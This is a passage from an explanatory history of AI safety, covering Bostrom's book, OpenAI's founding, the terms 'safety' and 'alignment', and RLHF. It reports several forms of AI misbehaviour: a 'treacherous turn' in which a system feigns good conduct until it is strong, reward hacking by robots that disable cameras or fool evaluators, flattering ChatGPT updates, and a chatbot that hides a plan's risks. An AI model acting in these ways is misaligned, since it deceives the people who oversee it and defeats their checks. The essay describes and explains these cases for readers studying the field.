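Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system can do most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. If the whole process took days or weeks, the leading project could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

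The formula helped to organise the question but did not answer it, because nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave. Legg had made the same point to LessWrong in 2011, when he wrote that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even an ideal system might gain less and less from each extra computer.

Much of the rest of the book explains why control would be hard. Bostrom restates the claims that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while its makers can still stop it, then pursues goals they would object to once it is strong. Because a system with such goals has good reason to behave well at first, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good behaviour later. In another example, people ask a machine to make them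 smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

He divides the possible remedies into limiting what the system can do, such as by locking it in a box, and choosing what it wants. He expects the limits to work only for a while. Writing down the right goals directly looks hopeless to him, so he prefers schemes in which the AI works out what people would want on reflection. One of his main examples is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

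Readers of the book could come to fear two things. The first superintelligence to be built might escape everyone's control, or it might obey one company or government, which would then rule everyone else. Bostrom took both possibilities seriously. They call for different precautions, but people in Silicon Valley often didn't distinguish between them.

The book found readers there quickly. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bill Gates also recommended it. He said he was "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence" (quoted in the *Superintelligence FAQ*) and didn't understand why some people weren't.

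Two months before Bostrom's book appeared, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell published an article in The Independent with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. That October, Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

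Critics pointed out that Hawking and Musk had no expertise in AI, but Russell had co-written the standard textbook. In a reply on the website Edge that November, he made the argument without invoking demons or consciousness. He wrote that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly. A system that runs a factory solely to maximise output, for example, will let the river be poisoned, because its objective doesn't include the river. AI researchers already knew this behaviour from ordinary optimisation software, but they disputed whether such a system would ever be powerful enough to threaten everyone.

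Hassabis tried to calm these fears. In the 2016 article he noted with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped giving such warnings after the two met, and he had given Musk a similar talk.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Tegmark and Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute with three others in 2014 to reduce the risks from powerful technologies. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it held a private conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tegmark later wrote that the aim was to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Vernor Vinge and Robin Hanson, who had been arguing about superintelligence for years, attended alongside established AI researchers such as Russell, Rich Sutton and Tom Dietterich. DeepMind's three founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever also attended. Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, co-founded OpenAI later that year.

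The open letter that came out of the meeting is about a page long. Its signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." In the letter itself, they did not mention extinction or superintelligence, predict when AGI might arrive, or ask anybody to slow down. Superintelligence appears only near the end of an attached list of research priorities, after self-driving cars, unemployment, autonomous weapons and computer security.

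Thousands of people signed the letter, including Hawking, Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, also signed, although he thought fears of an AI takeover were far-fetched. He could sign without changing his mind, because someone who believed that AGI was a century away could still want software that doesn't fail in a car or a hospital. Many computer scientists were already working on that under names like verification. The letter also called for more research in their field and proposed no limits on it.

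The letter's signatures made the organisers more respectable. A graduate student could now say that the leaders of the field endorsed AI safety as a topic. But the signatures don't show how many of those leaders worried about human survival, and news reports that presented the letter as a warning from Hawking and Musk misled readers about what most signatories had agreed to.

Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute a few days after the letter came out. He let the institute choose the recipients. It received nearly 300 applications and in July 2015 announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams, funded partly by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Like the letter, the grants covered a broad range of topics. One went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for work on superintelligent systems. Others funded research on AI that can explain its decisions, the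 economic effects of automation, and human control of weapons.

Musk's gift would have been trivial for Google but was very large for this field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift could have funded both for five years. Much of it went to university researchers who were new to the subject.

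### OpenAI

A month after the letter, Altman published a much blunter blog post. *Machine intelligence, part 1* opens by claiming that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In the second part, he called for governments to regulate the development of such machines. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

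The private discussion that followed became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. A LessWrong user gathered the messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, owned by a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

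A month later, Altman sent Musk a plan. A team of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. For the board, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring staff to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might compromise humanity's safety.

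Altman had also been preparing a public letter in favour of regulation. He now suggested holding it back until the lab was running, so that he could release it as someone building AI. On this view, anyone who wanted to influence the technology needed to be among the people making it. Many people who later joined AI companies out of worry about AI have reasoned the same way.

Musk explained in court in April 2026 why the prospect of Google winning frightened him. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Page now controlled DeepMind, and Musk was afraid of its founder as well. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." He thought DeepMind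 probably had a more than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years.

Musk was describing a competitor, and people at DeepMind reject his account. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of what the emails contain about the company "absolute rubbish". According to The Decoder (2024), he added that DeepMind had opened its labs to Musk and the others, and that they had abused its openness.

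OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, had evidently planned for about $100 million in funding, but Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to a company blog post described by Fortune (2024). On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. One recruit apparently joked that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side.

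The founders presented openness as their main protection. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He said it would be much worse if a single AI were a billion times more powerful than anything else and it went wrong or "Dr. Evil" got hold of it.

Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world in which atomic bombs are easy to build and any mistake in building one destroys a hemisphere. Its leaders, worried that one country might monopolise the bomb, send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Altman's plan dealt with the fear that the wrong person would control a superintelligence, but did little about the fear that nobody would be able to control it. In Alexander's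 view, a Dr. Evil who could make a superintelligence do what he wanted would be almost good news, because somebody would have solved the harder problem of controlling it.

The criticism reached the founders on 2 January 2016, when an acquaintance whose name the court documents leave out sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that the open approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He argued that if AI could suddenly improve itself very fast, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for the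 time being, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI had existed for three weeks. In March, Brockman prepared an answer for Wired conceding that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, so the founders didn't keep the idea entirely to themselves. But the idea is hard to reconcile with the launch, which they had built around spreading AI as widely as possible.

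These emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, since most of them date from before any of the quarrels. But two hostile parties chose which ones to release, for their own purposes, and the trial didn't settle which party had read them correctly. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury never ruled on the merits of his complaint.

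### Did the warnings start the race?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many of the same people together again at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. The principles covered dangers that the 2015 letter had left out. Planning for risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should match their expected impact, and anyone who designed AI to improve itself should do so under strict safety measures. Someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could still support the principle on planning, since it would then require almost none. Another principle called on teams to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. A year earlier Musk had written to Brockman and Altman that they must hire the best people or "get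 whipped by Deepmind", but he signed the principles, as did Hassabis and Sutskever.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint himself. He has written that OpenAI's launch did terrible damage to humanity's chances, because it destroyed the beginnings of cooperation and started a contest to reach AGI first. Legg had worried in 2011 that concern about AGI might set off an arms race. That had largely happened, with other companies racing against his own, DeepMind.

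The usual defence is that somebody would have built these companies anyway, and a good deal of evidence supports it. In 2012 a neural network by Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began to buy up talent in the field for ordinary commercial reasons. Google already had its own deep learning team, and Facebook set up a laboratory under LeCun in 2013. When Brockman surveyed salaries for Musk in early 2016, he found one engineer at Facebook earning $800,000 a year and an OpenAI founder who had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million there. Hassabis also wanted AGI without needing anyone's warning, as he had been preparing to work on AI since he was about 20.

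The defence is weaker for the particular companies and their timing. In 2010 the commercial rush hadn't begun, and DeepMind depended on an investor its founders had met through the Singularity Institute. OpenAI's founders could have stayed in well-paid jobs, and in their emails they gave fear of Google as a main reason for starting the company. Without the warnings, there would probably still have been large AI laboratories by the late 2010s, but fewer of them might have set out to build AGI, and they might have started later, though nobody can say how much later. Altman already relied on the same defence in his first email to Musk, where he assumed that AI was "going to happen anyway".

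## How did "Friendly AI" become "AI safety" and "AI alignment"?

When Altman planned OpenAI in June 2015, he promised Musk that safety would be a first-class requirement. Fifteen years earlier, the few people who shared this concern called their goal "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky was using the term by October 2000, eight months before he published *Creating Friendly AI*. That month, members of the Extropians list discussed a talk he had given on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had been in the audience. According to Yudkowsky, Minsky thought that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to prevent interference. Yudkowsky considered this a beginner's version of the problem and dismissed Minsky.

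In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean outward behaviour that a person "would roughly call 'friendly'", whatever went on inside the AI, and explained that the AI didn't need a copy of human friendship instincts. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a paper from his institute, instead defined Friendly AI as AI with "benevolent motivations" that stay stable while it improves itself. A system with dubious motives that always behaved well would be Friendly under the first definition but not the second. The same ambiguity between behaviour and motives later carried over to the term "alignment".

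### Who coined "AI safety"?

UofL News, the University of Louisville's news service, credits the university's computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. This seems to be a conference paper that appeared in print two years later, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), which proposed "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". Yampolskiy may well have coined this longer name.

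Yampolskiy probably didn't coin the shorter term, "AI safety", and such ordinary words may not have a single inventor. Yudkowsky and colleagues already mention research on "AI safety technologies" in their 2010 paper, although the online copy was typeset again in 2012 or later and the wording could have changed then. Yampolskiy's own paper mentions "a common theme in AI safety research", as if such research already existed, and suggests that the Singularity Institute's advocacy may have helped to bring the topic into mainstream publications. The document it cites for that advocacy has the same title as the 2010 paper.

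Yampolskiy chose "safety engineering" as an alternative to "machine ethics", whose practitioners were debating whether machines should follow Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. He thought the debate would never end, because no moral code would satisfy all of humanity. Engineers could work on making a machine safe and law-abiding without settling the debate.

One of his proposals was to lock up a superintelligent AI and ask it only "safe questions", meaning ones people could answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cancer cures that are equally promising and would each take three years to test, and asks the AI which to test first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message, and a bad answer only delays the cure by three years. For the longer term, he challenged researchers to build self-improving systems in which every generation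 could prove it was safe.

The new name left out the main question behind "Friendly AI", which was what goals a powerful machine should have, but it still referred to superintelligence. Yampolskiy wanted review boards that could restrict or ban research leading to AGI, and he exempted programs that sort mail or check spelling because they posed no existential risk. MIRI took an interest in the idea, and its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Yampolskiy in an interview published by MIRI how safety engineering differed from machine ethics. By August 2014, MIRI was using the phrase "AGI safety" in its own writing and arguing that AGI would bring new kinds of danger, not just larger versions of those in existing software (MIRI, 2014).

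### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The term "AI safety" spread widely in 2015 and 2016, and its meaning broadened. The paper that best shows the change is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released in June 2016. The *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a landmark. "Concrete Problems" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices.

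- **Negative side effects.** The robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't include the vase.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody has dropped. Its owner can't check every object it picks up, so it has to learn the difference from only a little human feedback.
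- **Safe exploration.** The robot learns by trying things out, and one of the things it might try is putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups five problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking happen when designers specify the wrong objective. Oversight is hard when they know the right objective but can't practically check the system against it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from too narrow a set of examples.

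In 2001, people on the Extropians list told Yudkowsky to come back with running code. Amodei and colleagues gave machine learning researchers problems they could start on immediately, and proposed experiments for each, many of them in small simulated worlds. They acknowledged that much of the public discussion had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion vague.

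David Krueger, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, sees the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an attempt to make that work respectable by giving it the same name as work on stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives "Concrete Problems" as an example. He thinks the attempt partly succeeded but had a drawback. When he became a research director at the British government's AI institute, he found that Yarin Gal, who held the same post, called his own field AI safety, without the word "existential".

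Krueger's reading is plausible given who wrote the paper. One of the six was Christiano, who was already writing about how to control very capable AI, and Amodei had read drafts of Altman's 2015 post about the danger of superhuman machines. But they may simply have thought that the robot and a superintelligence posed the same problems at different scales. Krueger himself once gave a milder explanation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observe that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those smaller problems "for the sake of concreteness".

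Discussion of existential risk from AI became hard to find in the technical literature. Critch and Krueger reviewed five research agendas, including "Concrete Problems" and one by MIRI, but knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed the risk at length. A student could read the main papers and find only a few paragraphs about it, even though fear of this risk had led to some of those papers.

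The name also puzzled people who worked on safety in other industries. In 2018 a member of a mailing list for system-safety engineers recommended an AI safety researcher's website. In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) replied that the term might not have "anything to do with safety as we conceive it", and quoted a list of supposed safety risks that included biased models and tampering with training data.

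### Where "alignment" came from

The phrase "value alignment" appeared in AI research long before MIRI used it. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) started from economists' principal-agent problem of how to get someone who acts for you, but wants different things, to pursue your aims. Here the agent was a machine that also perceived the world differently from its user. Shapiro and Schachter identified the conditions the two would need for trust and proved that these can always be created. The paper appeared in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, alongside papers on software for cars and on how primates learn safely. It received little attention, and a count about two decades later found 18 citations.

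The modern usage of "alignment" dates from late 2014. Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, recalls that MIRI and Stuart Russell were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" now that the subject was becoming a real field. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". He says Russell suggested "alignment" in conversation and MIRI liked it.

MIRI's drafts support the timing. Bensinger checked them and found that the research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November, although some earlier drafts already described systems as reliably aligned with their programmers' intentions. That November, Russell also wrote about "the value alignment problem" in his reply on Edge. On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished document, whose title begins "Aligning Superintelligence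 with Human Interests".

The story of the conversation is less certain than the dates of the drafts. Bensinger told readers to treat his longer account with caution, and reported that Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda, had skimmed the account and remembered events slightly differently. When asked later at a public event, Russell said he hadn't coined the name. This is consistent with Bensinger's account, since Russell could have suggested a phrase he had seen elsewhere, perhaps in the 2002 paper, though there is no evidence that he had read it. Russell's reported dislike of "the control problem" is odder, because he subtitled his 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

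Yudkowsky objected to "control problem" because it sounds adversarial, as if the AI already had the wrong goals and somebody had to fight it. He thought "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what a bridge is for, and he wanted people to think of AI in the same way. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it didn't want people to conclude that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

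A Friendly AI benefits human beings by definition, but writers who used "aligned" could each decide what the AI should be aligned with. It might be the user's instructions, a company's interests or the values of the whole human race.

### How the word spread

In 2016 Christiano still preferred the name "AI control" and used it as his blog's title. He renamed the blog "AI Alignment" within two years, after Bensinger suggested the term to him by email. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, and in July the AI Alignment Forum opened. Wikipedia's editors changed the heading "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. That October, the writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, which brought the phrase to general readers.

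When Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis in 2021, he thought "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. This was one insider's impression, but people who wanted to talk about human survival did have a reason to use another word, because "safety" had come to include self-driving cars. "Alignment" would soon also become popular with people who had never worried about extinction.

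### Four things that "aligned" can mean

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It lists three challenges: making a system that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are good, and making sure the system cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. Elsewhere it uses "aligned" for the second challenge only, warning that even reliable designs are beneficial only if they are "aligned with human interests".

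Bensinger says that MIRI meant something broader from the start: getting good outcomes from powerful AI by any technical means that worked, including locking the system in a box or limiting its abilities. The 2001 definition of Friendly AI supports him to some extent because it emphasises behaviour. So does Yudkowsky's later definition of alignment as the whole study of how to build advanced AI so that running it turns out well. The 2014 definition doesn't support him, because it is about the system's goals. By July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators.

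MIRI later moved further from questions about humanity's values because it had come to believe that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to work out something like coherent extrapolated volition in time. Its test problem became how to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or destructive. There is almost no ethical disagreement about this task, so it isolates the difficulty of getting a very powerful system to pursue any chosen goal.

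Russell thought the main difficulty was that nobody can write down what people value. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he proposed a robot whose only objective is to fulfil human values. The robot starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them mainly by watching what people do. On Edge, he gave the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning. It should learn that this person values coffee, not start to want coffee itself.

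*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper that Russell co-wrote, turns the idea into a game between a human and a robot. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. A robot designed to maximize the reward therefore has an incentive to learn θ by watching the human, and the human has an incentive to teach it. This gives the robot a reason to defer to people, at least while it still has something to learn from them.

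Russell wrote about the values of the human race, but other researchers meant something narrower. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that when people in AI were asked what they meant by "value-aligned", they usually said "the user's values". It points out that political scientists and economists would call those preferences. A user's preferences may be selfish or cruel, and an AI that serves them perfectly may be bad for everyone else.

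Christiano's 2018 definition calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. It doesn't mention humanity's values or the final outcome. The institute's 2010 paper already contained the idea of judging a system by what it is trying to do. In that paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, but that an inspection might show that it was searching for winning positions.

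Some people on the Alignment Forum complained that Christiano had narrowed an established term. He replied that Yudkowsky's broad definition was very bad, because it would cover all of AI ethics and even work on making AI more capable, as long as that work improved the outcome. They also argued about which usage came first, which was hard to settle because Yudkowsky's page was undated. Christiano eventually accepted that the page was older than he had thought. He now calls his version "intent alignment".

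The fourth meaning came with large language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't reliably follow instructions. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that it could still do tasks such as translation if users wrote a prompt that made the answer a likely continuation. To get the French for "apple", they could write a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", and put "apple" at the end. GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme".

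Further training turned such models into products that did what people asked. In January 2022 OpenAI announced the result under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Krueger writes that problems which most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight. The problems also changed, because researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what they wanted. The earlier question was whether the model *wanted* to do what they wanted. A model that gives a wrong translation because it doesn't know the word is misaligned in the newer sense but not in the earlier one.

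By then, the reputations of "safety" and "alignment" had reversed. Krueger recalls a researcher recently telling him that he only did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

### One restaurant plan, four verdicts

Suppose a man wants to put his family's savings into a restaurant. He asks a chatbot to write an enthusiastic plan to show his wife, and tells it to leave out the risks. It is clear from the figures he gives it that the rent will be higher than the likely takings. The chatbot writes a cheerful, persuasive plan that doesn't mention this.

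| What "aligned" means | Is the chatbot aligned? |
|---|---|
| It follows instructions | Yes. He got exactly what he asked for. |
| It is trying to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | The plan doesn't show this. A model that was trying to help him and a model that was only after a good rating could write the same text. |
| It defers to what people value (Russell) | Probably not. It never checked whether he would want to know about the rent, and it ignored his wife's interests. |
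| Running it leads to good outcomes (Yudkowsky's broad definition) | It depends what happens next. If the company that runs the chatbot adds an automatic warning about the rent, things may turn out well with the same model. |

Christiano's definition also depends on who the operator is. The company may have told the model never to mislead people about money, in which case obeying the man means disobeying the company. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes between doing what users intend, what they prefer and what would be in their best interest. The man intended to get a persuasive plan, for example, but he might still have preferred to hear about the rent. The lecture adds a fourth possibility, that the AI should do what is morally right, because the first three leave out everybody except the user.

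So the company and the man's wife could both be telling the truth when the company says its model is aligned and she says it isn't. Krueger adds that a company that calls a model aligned can only mean that the model seems aligned to its own staff, since nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned. He thinks the confusions about the word all make the situation look better than it is. That seems right for company announcements, but the looser meanings can also make a model look worse, because someone who calls every harmful mistake "misalignment" will apply the word to a model that was trying to help but made an arithmetic error.

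Researchers still haven't settled on one meaning of "alignment." *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews 172 articles on value alignment, partly to suggest a more precise definition of the term.

### Newer names

Some people responded to the blurring by coining names that would be harder to blur. In 2020, Critch and Krueger adopted "existential safety" for work on human survival. They did not think that the AI systems of the time posed an existential risk. They argued that solutions to present problems, such as self-driving cars that endanger people, would help later if they also worked on much more capable systems, but would otherwise give false confidence. They also considered AI ethics relevant, because unfair or unaccountable systems could threaten everyone once they had enough power. Burden and colleagues use "existential safety" in their history of the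 field, but the name has not replaced "AI safety". Others online prefer the deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism".

OpenAI introduced "superalignment" in July 2023 as the name of a team that would work out how to align AI much more intelligent than people. It used a separate name because existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and might fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein had defined "aligned" in 2014 as a property of smarter-than-human systems only, but by 2023 the word was so closely associated with chatbots that expressing its original meaning required a prefix. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

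Governments had meanwhile adopted the older term, "AI safety". Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both renamed their institutes in 2025, for political as well as practical reasons. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, although its tasks include testing models for risks to national security. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

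## How did alignment become ordinary work inside the AI companies?

In 2016 only a handful of people at AI companies had the job of keeping future AI systems under human control. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI that summer, soon after he and his colleagues released "Concrete Problems", and Paul Christiano followed early the next year. Jan Leike came to DeepMind from Bostrom's institute at Oxford to work on safety with Legg.

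Ten years later, a failed alignment test can hold up a product. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors everything the model does internally, including the reasoning it writes out before answering. Much of this change goes back to a training method that the early safety teams did not devise for products.

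### Training from human comparisons

The early teams worked mostly on toy problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, turned dangers like those of the cleaning robot into small computer games. In one, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and stepping on a certain square makes every tomato look watered to the agent. DeepMind tried two standard learning agents on the games, and neither did well.

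OpenAI and DeepMind also worked together on a more basic problem, which is that designers can often recognize the behavior they want but can't write it down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, including Legg and Amodei, had people watch pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and pick the one that looked closer to the goal. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. One researcher spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was clumsier. On other simulated robot tasks, 700 choices worked nearly as well as giving the program the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed.

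For a language model, the method works like this:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them from best to worst.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. It gives every answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

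   P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

   With scores of 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.
4. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to increase is

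   r − β log(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, p_old is the probability before this stage began, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the old one.

The last step includes a penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. It learned from ordinary answers, so a language model that drifts too far may produce strange text that scores well but that nobody would like. People can be fooled too. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

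Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, with the help of about 40 contractors. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on tests of bias. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

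A company that wants helpful answers faces much the same problem as a theorist who wants a machine with good values. Neither can define the goal, but both can ask people which of two results is better. So a method from people worried about superintelligence suited chatbots well, and AI companies soon needed many people to do "alignment" in the newer sense of getting a model to do what they want.

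People still disagree about whether this was good for safety. Some who fear AI catastrophe think the method mainly helped start a commercial race while hiding the hard part of the problem. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, replied in a 2023 essay that the idea was so simple that others would soon have found it, and that researchers had to get it working before they could study harder failures. He is convincing that others would have found the idea, but less convincing about the timing, because a year's delay might have changed the rush of investment that ChatGPT set off.

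The method also rewards whatever raters approve of, which isn't always what is true or good for them. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's outputs agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

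### The founding of Anthropic

Some of the people behind this work left OpenAI before it became a product. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. His co-founders included his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI; Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3; Chris Olah; Jack Clark; and the physicist Jared Kaplan. They were experts in making models more capable. Amodei and Kaplan had worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. According to the transcript of a Bloomberg interview, scaling laws helped lead to ChatGPT.

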